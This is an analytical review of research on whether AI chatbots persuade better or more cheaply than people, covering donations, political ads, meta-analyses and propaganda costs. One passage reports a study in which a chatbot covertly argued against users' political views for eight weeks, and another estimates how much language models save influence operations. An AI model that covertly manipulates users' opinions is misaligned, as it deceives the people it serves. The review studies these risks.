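Claude raised more money than the canvassers, both by persuading more people to give and by getting larger gifts. The share of recipients who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude (95% interval 2.6 to 9.5), and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9p larger (10.0p to 15.8p).

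The average donation per person is the share who gave multiplied by the average gift. Suppose that 80% of the canvassers' recipients gave an average of 60p. These starting figures are invented, but they fit the reported differences:

- Canvassers: 0.80 × 60p = 48.0p per person
- Claude: 0.86 × 72.9p = 62.7p per person

Claude's lead is 14.7p. The lead would have been 3.6p if Claude had only increased the share of people who gave, and 10.3p if it had only increased the size of the gifts. So most of the lead came from larger gifts. Other starting figures that fit the results lead to the same conclusion.

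The figure for gift size isn't a clean comparison, though, because the people who gave after talking to Claude differ somewhat from those who gave after talking to a canvasser. Claude's extra givers may have been reluctant donors who gave only a few pence. If so, they lowered its average, and Claude's effect on people who would have given anyway was larger than 12.9p.

### The choice of prompt

For the donation experiment, the researchers replaced the information prompt from the political conversations with one instructing Claude to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. The original information strategy had produced the fewest signatures of the eight tested in the second petition experiment.

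They chose this prompt before collecting the data, so they couldn't try several against the canvassers and report the best. A different prompt, which let the model combine all the strategies, had produced the most petition signatures. Claude might have raised more money with that prompt, but the experiment didn't test it, and a prompt that gets more signatures may not get more donations.

Recipients rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about. The largest gaps, on a 0–100 scale, were for helping recipients form a plan to act (15.0 points) and leading them step by step towards a commitment (12.6). Neither technique was in Claude's prompt, which suggests that Claude did more than follow its instructions. The gap for explaining what a donation would achieve was 10.3 points. But recipients may have given higher ratings because they had been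 persuaded, so the ratings don't show which technique raised the money.

### Fundraisers without a face or a voice

Canvassers make their living by talking to people in person. In a typed chat, they couldn't use their voice or facial expressions, or see when someone was losing interest. They also couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing while waiting for a reply. But they knew the charity, and they competed for the same prizes as in the political experiment.

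The result is therefore good evidence about fundraising by text but weak evidence about fundraising door to door. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, which suggests that seeing and hearing a person may add less than expected. But a video can't respond to viewers, and watching one doesn't pressure them to be generous. A person at the door can make refusing feel awkward, an advantage the canvassers largely lost when recipients made their choice in an online survey.

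The experiment also did not test a version of Claude limited to writing as briefly and slowly as a person. In the political conversations, those limits had removed the AI's entire lead over coached debaters. It is unclear whether they would do the same for donations, especially since the petition experiments found no link between how much people learned and whether they signed.

Recipients weren't told that the request might come from an AI, and a charity that disclosed this could get a different result. In YouGov's *Bots for good?*, 59% of British adults opposed AI-personalized donation appeals, though people who oppose them might still give. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes experiments with openly labeled appeals in which the wording determined whether an AI or a human fundraiser did better. In the first, people intended to give an AI fundraiser 69.8 out of 100 tokens when the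 story was in the first person and 44.8 when it was in the third. These were intentions, so they don't show how much a label would change actual donations.

### A one-pound decision

Both papers measured what people did with money the researchers had just given them. Giving away an unexpected £1 is easier than giving £1 of one's own, and much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment. The firm's past campaigns for Save the Children had raised an average of £36.50 per donor. At 6.6p per conversation, the canvassers would have fallen far short of covering their pay of £140 an hour, but no charity would employ them to ask for only £1.

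The stakes were equally small for Claude and the canvassers, so they don't explain why Claude won. But Claude's lead might not grow in proportion to the sum, and could even shrink or reverse. A few facts about what a donation buys may be enough to persuade someone to give another 15p, while getting their bank details may depend more on whether they trust the person asking. Neither paper tested how the lead changes with larger sums.

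### Giving again after four and a half months

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers invited the recipients back and gave them a new £1 bonus. They detected no effect of either Claude or the canvassers on how much people donated this time. They had not preregistered this follow-up.

The follow-up could have missed a small lasting effect. In the political experiments, about 15% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained after five to ten months. The same share of its effect on donations would be about 3p per person. In the earlier version of the paper, the margin of error for Claude's immediate effect was about 6p either way. The follow-up could not include more people than the original experiment, so it would probably have missed a 3p effect.

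If a message's effect fades, that would matter more for monthly donations, which people can cancel once their enthusiasm wears off, than for single gifts, which the charity has already received.

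## Chatbots against campaign ads, and the cost of each persuaded voter

Political campaigns reach most voters through advertisements, which can play to millions without requiring a conversation. In two experiments, Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with persuasive videos, including real campaign ads. They then estimated the cost per persuaded voter.

### A teacher's video

In December 2024, researchers recruited 5,198 Americans and tried to win support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition, the lower rate that public colleges charge local residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers chose this video because it had been very persuasive in an earlier study. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself either as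 an AI or as Nicole, a teacher from Texas. The control group watched an unrelated video.

Recipients answered three questions about college costs for undocumented immigrants, immediately and again five weeks later. The table shows the average persuasive effect in points on a five-point scale.

| | Immediately | After five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.363 | 0.206 |
| Teacher's video | 0.349 | 0.196 |
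| AI advantage | 0.014 | 0.010 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the experiment was large enough for this to be fairly good evidence of parity. Converted to a 0–100 scale, the immediate AI advantage is less than half a point, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 1.7. Claude was equally persuasive when presented as an AI and as Nicole. About a third of recipients didn't return after five weeks, but the share was similar in every group.

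### Real campaign ads

Few campaigns can get voters to watch a three-minute video, so in March 2025 the researchers compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with real campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds. This experiment had 5,267 participants and covered three issues. The table gives effects on the share of recipients who agreed, in percentage points, and the AI advantage on the five-point scale. Asterisks mark significant differences.

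| Position | Ad effect | Claude's effect | AI advantage (share) | AI advantage (scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 9.7 | 12.5 | 2.6 | 0.030 |
| For in-state tuition | 19.1 | 20.3 | 1.4 | −0.033 |
| For letting transgender people use the restroom that matches their gender | 9.8 | 6.0 | −3.6* | −0.131* |
| All three | – | – | −0.1 | −0.059* |

(The AI advantages come from separate estimates, so they differ slightly from a simple subtraction.)

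On the pooled scale, the ads did slightly better than the chatbots, by the equivalent of 1.5 points out of 100. Nearly all of that lead comes from the transgender rights ad, because the differences on the other two issues cancel out. The ads took at most a minute, while a chat could last just over eight minutes.

### Have newer chatbots overtaken ads?

In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. On average, these chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video by a human advocate.

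But Claude 3.7 had already raised support by 20.3 points in the earlier experiment. Surprisingly, the newer chatbots had the same effect, even though they wrote about twice as many words per conversation. They took the lead because the human video's effect was smaller this time (13.5 points instead of 19.1). The researchers assigned participants at random, so the AI advantage of 6.8 points is sound for this group, but it is weak evidence that better models made the difference.

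The minimum wage result is less reliable because a technical fault showed recipients a blank page instead of the ad. The researchers substituted the 9.7-point effect from the earlier experiment and reweighted it to match the new participants, which lowered it to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so the adjustment doubled their lead from about 4 points to 8, even though the two samples differed only slightly in the traits the researchers compared.

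A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on 6,157 people but included no ads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (11.8). Instructing the models to persuade with information, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their political conversations, raised Claude's estimated effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A campaign would therefore have to test its prompt with the model it planned to use.

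### How the researchers calculated the cost

The cost of persuading a voter depends on the price of reaching someone and the chance that this changes their mind:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / persuasive effect

A "persuaded voter" here is one additional supporter of a policy. Chen and colleagues sometimes call this a vote, but they didn't measure how anyone voted.

They took the persuasive effect from the first experiment's results after five weeks, which they put at about 5 percentage points for both Claude and the video. That is close to the average across the three questions. The tuition question alone gives about 7 points, and using that figure would lower all the costs below proportionally.

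People pay less attention to an ad at home than in a paid survey. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive if it ran as a YouTube ad that viewers couldn't skip. They used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05, or one person in 2,000. Practitioners put the price of such ads at $50 per 1,000 views during the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view. The cost per persuaded voter is then

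$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

The researchers estimated the cost of a conversation for three ways of recruiting people. They ran ads on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They then ran similar ads offering $1 for taking part. Finally, they calculated the cost of hiring people on the survey site Prolific. Running the model added only about 5 cents per conversation.

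| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column divides each cost by the full 5-point effect. For Prolific, for instance, $2.39 / 0.05 is about $48. The published version of the paper has nearly the same result, $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

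### Why the chatbot looks cheaper

The researchers reduced the ad's effect to a hundredth of its size in the survey but didn't reduce the chatbot's at all. They acknowledge this unequal adjustment, but the result depends almost entirely on it. The median expert expected 14% of the ad's effect to remain, which gives an effect of 0.7 points and a cost of about $7 per persuaded voter. The most optimistic expert expected 60% to remain, which gives a cost of $1.67 per persuaded voter.

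The price of ads is uncertain too. In Google's data, it is $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, far below the practitioners' figure of $50. The next table shows the cost per persuaded voter under different assumptions.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Ad at $50 per 1,000 views | Ad at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $5 to $16 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
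| 14% | $7 | $0.39 to $1.16 | $341 to $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $0.09 to $0.27 | $80 to $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $0.05 to $0.16 | $48 to $74 |

Chen and colleagues compare the $100 in the first row with the $48 to $74 in the last. Within any single row, the ad is far cheaper per persuaded voter, because a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as an ad view, even at the higher ad price, and the two had about the same effect. The chatbot can be cheaper only if the share of its effect that remains outside the survey is at least 48 times the ad's share. Even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect, the ad is cheaper once about 2% of its own effect remains.

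Outside an experiment, a chatbot's effect could plausibly shrink less than a video ad's, because someone who answers a chatbot is paying attention, while someone waiting for a YouTube video may look away from the ad. But the chatbot's effect would probably still shrink. The researchers noticed that people from Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people from Meta, and anyone who clicks on an ad about immigrants' tuition may already have a firm opinion on the issue. If half of the chatbot's effect remained, each persuaded voter would cost $96 to $147.

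Chen and colleagues defend the 1% figure by pointing out that campaign contact often has minimal effects in real elections and that experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They may be right, and if so, even $100 per persuaded voter could be too low an estimate for an ad. But a chatbot run by a campaign is also campaign contact, so the same doubt applies to it.

The calculation has two smaller flaws. First, the experts estimated how much of the immediate effect would remain one day after viewing, but the researchers applied that estimate to the effect after five weeks. Any fading on the first day is therefore counted twice against the ad. Second, the 5-point effect comes from the three-minute video. The short ads had large immediate effects, but nobody measured how long those lasted.

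A modest gain in persuasiveness wouldn't change the result much. In August 2025, chatbots were 1.5 times as persuasive as the human video on tuition. If they kept that advantage, a conversation would still cost 32 to 49 times as much as an ad for the same amount of persuasion.

The cost depends more on how long after the conversation the effect is measured. The researchers estimated an immediate effect of about 13 points, which would lower the chatbot's cost to $18 to $28 per persuaded voter on the day of the conversation. If only 15% of that effect remained, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up after five to ten months, the cost would rise to $123 to $189. The effects of ads presumably fade too, so fading matters more for when a campaign should spend its money than for which method it should choose.

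### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

Conversations are expensive because recruiting people is expensive, as few will talk to a political chatbot. The unpaid Meta ad reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything. With so few conversations, the true cost of each could easily be anywhere from about $3 to $5.

Payment brought in more people, but 59% of the 248 who came through the paid ad wrote nothing to the chatbot. The $53 estimate counts everyone who wrote at least one message. Only 73 people wrote two or more, and counting just those raises the estimate to $73, about the same as without payment. Participants in the survey experiments typically wrote four messages, so even these 73 conversations may have been less persuasive than theirs.

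Chen and colleagues also conclude that ads are easier to scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so having a chatbot talk to all of them would persuade only about 5,500 people. Showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000.

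Per million people reached, the YouTube ads would persuade 500 and the Meta campaign about 440. These are nearly the same, so the figures don't show that ads scale better than chatbots recruited through Meta. The ads look this weak only because of the 1% assumption. With the median expert's 14%, the YouTube campaign would persuade 294,000 people.

In the 2026 midterm elections, some campaigns tried to use AI chatbots to start conversations with voters by text message. They included the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI" in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the bots can talk to thousands of voters at once and record what each one wants, but people in the texting industry disagree about whether AI will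 make campaign texts more useful or leave them as annoying as before.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 1,000 targeted voters, that is 17 replies and two or three long exchanges.

Whether this is expensive depends on what counts as a conversation. If contacting each voter cost 3 cents, an invented figure, a reply would cost about $1.76, less than any of the methods Chen and colleagues tried. But each long exchange would cost about $12, and if only those persuade anyone, a persuaded voter would cost more than $230, even with the full 5-point effect.

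Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion had little effect on the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many things can make polls wrong, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. AI also reduces the cost of making an ad but not of airing it. The response rate better supports Tadepalli's main point, that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon (2026) makes the same point in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

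Using AI may also damage a campaign's reputation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. None of them received a message from a chatbot. Participants found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom than outreach by a human, and they judged the organization behind it more harshly. AI consistently did worse on five outcomes, but willingness to take part was not one of them, so the experiment is better evidence that AI outreach reduces trust than that it further lowers response rates.

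### Persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to influence its users without paying to reach them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

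Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade. But a chatbot that waits for users to mention a policy will often have little chance to argue about it, while people in a survey experiment have agreed to discuss it.

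Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. A small effect could still matter if enough people used the chatbot. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Covert persuasion that shifted 1% of them would reach 1.2 million people, at almost no cost per person. But a campaign can't buy this kind of access. Only someone who controls the chatbot could do this, and they would risk losing users if it became known.

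### The cost of human labor

AI saves the most money on work that people would otherwise do by hand. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimated the savings for propagandists who write social media posts. Press reports on Russian operations suggested that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, which puts the labor cost at 6 cents to $1.91 per post, with an average of 44 cents. A language model could generate a post for 0.06 to 2.4 cents.

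Most of that saving disappears if a person has to check every draft and throw some away. The cost then becomes

cost per usable post = (cost of checking a draft + cost of generating it) / share of drafts that are usable

Suppose checking a draft is five times as fast as writing one, so checking costs about 9 cents per draft, and generating the draft costs 1 cent. If three-quarters of drafts are usable, each usable post costs about 13 cents, a saving of 70% over writing it by hand. If only a quarter are usable, each costs about 40 cents, a small saving. Musser tried many combinations of wages and checking speeds and found that a model starts to save money, on average, when about 25% of its drafts are usable. The usable share of GPT-3's vaccination messages was below that threshold with simple prompts and above it when the prompt included examples.

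By this estimate, a propagandist who published 10 million posts could save more than $3 million with a model whose output was usable three-quarters of the time. An operator who skipped checking the output, as the people behind DC Weekly apparently sometimes did, would save nearly the whole cost of writing. But Musser counted only the cost of producing text. Running fake accounts and getting posts in front of readers can cost more than writing the posts, and a model that only writes doesn't reduce those costs.

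Labor costs more in live conversations, because a person can't write one message and show it to thousands of people. A typical conversation in the first political experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted 14 minutes. At the rates they paid, that cost £2.80 for a random layperson, £7 for an elite debater and £33 for a professional canvasser, excluding any bonuses and time spent waiting for a partner. We can't infer what a campaign would pay from the £33, because the canvassers' £140 an hour was their pay for taking part in the study, not a market rate for canvassing.

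The laypeople's rate allows a rough cost comparison of AI and human persuaders in the same format. Chen and colleagues spent $2.34 to $3.63 to recruit each person for a chat. The model adds 5 cents to that. A layperson's time would instead add about $3.60, for a total of $5.94 to $7.23, so a conversation with a human would cost about two to two and a half times as much as one with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI also moved opinions 2.7 times as far as random laypeople did, so the same change in opinion would cost five to seven times as much with a human.

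This estimate combines American recruitment costs with British wages, and chats with longer AI messages would cost somewhat more than 5 cents. Even so, a campaign that has already decided to hold text conversations can save a lot by using AI. But if more than about 2% of an ad's effect survives outside the survey, the campaign would persuade more people by spending the same money on ads.

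## What the pooled estimates show

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate experiments into one average. Two meta-analyses found AI and human persuaders about equally persuasive, and a third, run by AI agents, found AI slightly more persuasive. None of the three averages reliably predicts the result of a new experiment.

### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

Reviewers first convert each experiment's result into Hedges' g, which is the AI advantage divided by the standard deviation of recipients' answers, corrected for small samples. If AI messages moved people 5 points further than human messages did, and the standard deviation is 20 points, the value before correction is 5/20 = 0.25. Reviewers then multiply this by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of recipients. With 200 recipients, the correction lowers the value by less than half a percent.

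The choice of standard deviation matters more. In the quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, recipients' compliance rate was 7.6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the human persuaders. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of single answers, which is about 48 points because each answer either complied or didn't, gives a g of 0.16. Dividing it by the standard deviation of each recipient's average over ten questions, which is roughly 20 points judging from the confidence interval, gives a g of 0.38.

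Reviewers then weight the experiments. Part of each result is luck, and the size of that luck is the sampling variance, about 2/n for two groups of n people. If every experiment measured the same true effect, the best weight would be 1 divided by the sampling variance. A random-effects meta-analysis instead allows the true effect to differ between experiments:

weight = 1 / (sampling variance + between-study variance)

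Suppose one experiment has 100 people per group and finds g = 0.25, while another has 1,000 per group and finds g = 0. Their sampling variances are 0.02 and 0.002, so chance alone would produce a squared difference of 0.022 on average. The actual squared difference is 0.25² = 0.0625. The excess, 0.0405, comes from real differences between the two experiments. It includes the variance of both true effects, so the between-study variance is half of it, about 0.02.

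The weights are then 1/0.04 = 25 and 1/0.022 = 45, and the average is

(25 × 0.25 + 45 × 0) / 70 = 0.09.

Without the between-study variance, the weights would have been 50 and 500, and the average would have been 0.02. A random-effects model, which includes that variance, therefore gives small experiments much more influence.

I² is the share of the variation that luck doesn't explain, here 0.0405/0.0625 = 65%. It is a percentage, so it doesn't show how far apart the true effects are. For that, reviewers can calculate a prediction interval, the range in which they expect the true effect in a new experiment to fall:

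average ± 1.96 × √(variance of the average + between-study variance)

The variance of the average is 1 divided by the sum of the weights, or 1/70. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −0.15 to 0.32, and the prediction interval, which is the range for a new experiment, runs from about −0.28 to 0.45. With so few experiments, the proper multiplier is much larger than 1.96. More experiments would narrow the confidence interval towards zero, but the prediction interval would stay wide as long as the true effects differed.

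### Chatbots, robot journalists and AI doctors

The largest meta-analysis, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), is mostly about other kinds of AI. It pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 people and found that "AI agents" were about as persuasive as humans overall. AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do, but did not differ significantly from humans in its effect on perceptions, attitudes or actual behavior.

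The AI agents included smart speakers, virtual influencers, recommendation systems and AI doctors, according to *The Era of AI*, an article from Huang's university, CityU in Hong Kong. The published summaries don't show how many of the 121 experiments used a language model, or how many only told people that a message came from an AI. But the paper appeared in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT, so few of the experiments can have tested anything comparable to it.

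Some experiments vary only the stated author of a message. In *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, Wang and Huang pooled 30 experiments on news "purportedly" written by machines and found that it seemed slightly less credible. Such experiments measure how people react to the idea of a machine author, whereas most experiments with language models deliberately hide that a machine wrote the message. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a language model argues as well as a person.

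AI also had a larger effect than humans on actual behavior in one-way communication, but not in two-way communication. CityU suggests that people follow a machine's advice because they think machines are accurate and objective, and that this tendency disappears once they can interact with the machine. The result could also be due to chance. Four outcomes and two directions of communication make eight comparisons, and if these were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about a third of the time.

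### Twelve estimates from seven papers

Hölbling and colleagues restricted their meta-analysis to direct comparisons of language models with humans. They searched five databases up to May 22, 2025, and found 112 different records. They read 49 papers in full and rejected 38 because of their methods and 4 because their authors didn't supply missing statistics when asked. The remaining 7 papers provided 12 estimates from 17,422 participants.

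The average AI advantage was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09 (p = .530). I² was 76%, so most of the variation between the results reflects real differences.

The search required a form of the word "persuade" in the title, so it may have missed relevant work. For instance, it would exclude Spitale and colleagues' paper on true and false tweets. The seven papers also don't include Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with political consultants or the test of 24 models on almost 26,000 Americans, although both titles contain "persuasiveness" or "persuasion".

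The choice of outcomes is open to question too. Hölbling and colleagues meant to use the measure closest to a real change in belief or behavior, and to use ratings of a message only if nothing else was available. But for the vaccination messages, they used ratings of effectiveness, even though Karinshak and colleagues had also asked about attitudes to vaccination.

### Why an average near zero doesn't mean parity everywhere

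The I² of 76% suggests that the average of zero combines experiments that AI won with others that it lost, rather than experiments that all found a tie. Hölbling and colleagues don't report a prediction interval, which would show the expected range of true effects, and they mistakenly describe their confidence interval as showing that range. Their sample sizes and I² imply a between-study variance of about 0.01, which gives a rough prediction interval of −0.21 to 0.26 for the true effect in a new experiment.

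If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, that range runs from 6 points in the humans' favor to 8 points in the AI's. GPT-3's policy messages shifted opinions by only 2 to 4 points in total. So the meta-analysis is compatible with either humans or AI clearly winning the next comparison.

The average is more certain, but even its confidence interval extends to an AI advantage of almost 3 points on the same scale. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because the analysis treats the 12 estimates as independent even though five papers supplied two each.

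Publication bias could also distort the average. Small experiments with dull results are less likely to be published, so the published ones may show larger effects than big experiments do. Egger's test, which looks for a link between an experiment's precision and its result, found this pattern (p = .018). Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many experiments are missing from one side of the spread of results, added none, and Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of bias is low. Neither test is very informative with only 12 estimates. The pattern could also have a cause other than publication bias, because the two smallest samples came from Salvi and colleagues' live debates, where GPT-4 may have done better for reasons unrelated to sample size.

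### A model that explains too much

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the type of model, the format and the subject explained why the results differed. None of the three made a significant difference on its own, but a regression with all three explained 82% of the variance between studies, and every coefficient was significant.

The table shows how they classified the seven papers. The last column gives the predicted AI advantage for each paper, calculated from the regression's published coefficients.

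| Experiments | Model | Format | Subject | Estimates | Predicted g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Claude 3 | Conversation | Other | 1 | −0.07 |
| Chatbots against campaign videos | Claude 3 | Conversation | Politics | 2 | −0.02 |
| Live debates | GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 | 0.22 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | Static | Health | 2 | −0.05 |
| Propaganda articles | GPT-3 | Static | Other | 1 | −0.10 |
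| Vaccination messages | GPT-3 | Static | Health | 2 | 0.17 |
| Policy messages | GPT-3 | Static | Politics | 2 | −0.05 |

No two papers share the same combination of model, format and subject. All the GPT-3 experiments used static messages, all the Claude experiments used conversations, and none of the conversations were about health. The regression fits the seven combinations using six adjustable numbers (a starting value and five coefficients). This is almost like fitting a straight line to two points, which always gives a perfect fit.

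The regression fits six coefficients to 12 estimates, which leaves six independent checks on its fit. Five of these compare two estimates from the same paper, which usually come from similar experiments by the same team. Only one tests whether the regression can explain differences between papers. The 82% therefore mainly shows that estimates from the same paper tended to agree.

The coefficients are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the regression, GPT-3 is more persuasive relative to humans than GPT-4 by 0.219 standard deviations, which is just the difference between the vaccination messages (0.167) and the health stories (−0.052). These were the only experiments that shared a format and subject but used different GPT models. They also differed in the kind of message, the human texts and the outcome, so the gap is weak evidence about the models.

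The advantage of conversations is just as fragile. The difference between formats was 0.05 standard deviations when format was analyzed alone, but 0.49, or about 15 points on the scale above, in the combined regression. None of the papers tested the same model on the same subject in both formats, so the larger estimate comes from comparing GPT-4's political debates with its health stories, then adjusting for the difference between politics and health in experiments with GPT-3.

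Hölbling and colleagues list both of Chen and colleagues' experiments as tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the first used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This does not affect the regression, which puts both models in one category. But they also classify both experiments as conversations, when only Claude conversed with participants and the human message was a video. These two estimates, which account for 48% of all participants in the meta-analysis, therefore mix the effect of the persuader with the effect of the format. Hölbling and colleagues had chosen strict criteria to avoid such mixtures.

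The regression's prediction for the quiz is also odd, because it puts Claude slightly behind the human persuaders when Claude actually won. In the separate analysis by subject, the "other" category, which contains only the quiz and the propaganda articles, averages below zero. The small gap between GPT-3 and the propagandists could not easily explain an average that low, so the quiz result may have entered the analysis with the wrong sign or size. Correcting such an error would raise the overall average by only about 0.02 to 0.04, but it could change the regression a lot because there are so few papers.

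Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may overfit, meaning that it describes quirks of these 12 results and would fail on new ones. A comparison with their earlier draft, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, suggests that the regression is unstable. The draft covered eight papers and 20,184 participants, and its average was almost the same (g = 0.01), but I² after the regression was 14% in the draft and 36% in the published version.

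### A meta-analysis by AI agents

In July 2026, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, a team that included two of Hölbling's co-authors, had AI agents repeat the work. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (2026) describes their system, which searches for papers, extracts the numbers and calculates the average. The whole process took about half an hour and cost $1.50. The system calculated an AI advantage of g = 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226) from 20 estimates in 8 papers, with an I² of 88%.

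This result doesn't establish that AI has pulled ahead, because it isn't limited to comparisons with human persuasion. The researchers asked the system for the effect of AI messages compared with "non-LLM or human-authored control messages", which also covers comparisons with a neutral text. Those comparisons show whether AI persuades at all. The system therefore included Bai and colleagues' third experiment, which had no persuasive messages by people.

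The political results suggest this wasn't an isolated case. The system's seven political estimates average 0.18 in AI's favor, but they all come from experiments by Bai and colleagues and by Goldstein and colleagues, in which GPT-3 was about as persuasive as people or slightly less so. Comparisons with the human texts could hardly average 0.18, so several of the seven must compare AI with the control condition.

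The system also seems to have counted Bai and colleagues' three experiments twice, because its list contains their published paper and another by Bai with a nearly identical title, the same models and the same policies. Another six estimates come from the vaccination study, which contributed three outcomes from each of two samples, so the same people's answers count three times. Together, the two sets make up 12 of the 20 estimates. One of the eight papers was irrelevant because it measured which messages people preferred, as the original meta-analysis's lead author confirmed. The system missed Chen and colleagues' experiments, which were the largest in the original.

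Taherinezhad and colleagues nevertheless describe the two averages as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. That tolerance is too wide here, because any average from −0.18 to 0.22 would count as agreeing with Hölbling and colleagues' 0.02, and that range includes both a clear human lead and a clear AI lead. Despite its problems, their estimate is the better one for judging whether AI is more persuasive than people.

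### Adding the experiments of 2026

No newer meta-analysis appears to have pooled the large experiments of 2026. Including them would raise the average, but by less than readers might expect from their size, because a between-study variance of 0.01 limits any experiment's weight to 1/0.01 = 100, however many participants it has. A debate estimate based on 300 people gets a weight of about 43.

If the standard deviation is again 30 points, AI's leads in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations are 0.27 standard deviations over random laypeople, 0.19 over tournament winners, 0.15 over elite debaters and 0.20 over canvassers. Adding all four to the original 12, with the same between-study variance, raises the average to about 0.08, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.14, so AI's lead would be statistically significant.

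But the first three comparisons share the same AI conversations, so they aren't independent. If a reviewer combines them into one estimate, the new average is about 0.06, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.12, so the difference is not significant. Whether a reviewer concludes that AI is more persuasive than people could therefore depend on whether they count this experiment as one estimate or three.

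These calculations use approximate weights, and the new results would also change the between-study variance. The calculations leave out the donation experiment. Reviewers could convert its result into standard deviations, but it isn't clear that they should combine it with effects on attitudes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, AI's effects on attitudes and on signing were nearly unrelated. If changing attitudes and changing actions take different skills, an average of the two effects wouldn't accurately describe either.

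### Is one average worth having?

A single average is of limited use because researchers chose which comparisons to run, and those comparisons are not a representative sample of the situations in which AI and people compete to persuade. The average will rise if the next five teams all test a new model against unpaid strangers, and fall if they all limit the model to short, slow messages, even if what AI and people can do stays the same.

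An average can differ from every result that went into it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second political experiment, the full-speed AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points and the constrained AI tied with them, so the average lead of about 2 points matches neither result.

Pooling makes more sense when experiments test nearly the same question, with similar human persuaders, the same format and the same kind of outcome. Bai and colleagues' two comparisons of static policy messages meet that standard, and combining them narrowed the uncertainty to about a point either way. Before reviewers could do the same for conversations, several teams would need to repeat the same comparison with current models.

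## How the choice of human opponent changes the result

Whether AI beats people at persuasion depends on which people it competes with. The table lists the main comparisons. A dash means the researchers offered no reward because people had made the material for another purpose.

| Comparison | Human opponent | Reward for success | Preparation | Medium | Model | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
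| Policy messages | Lay supporters of the policy | $100 for the best of 50 | None | Static text | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | About equal |
| Propaganda | Iranian and Russian propagandists | – | Published articles | Static text | GPT-3 | Narrow loss; no clear difference with human help |
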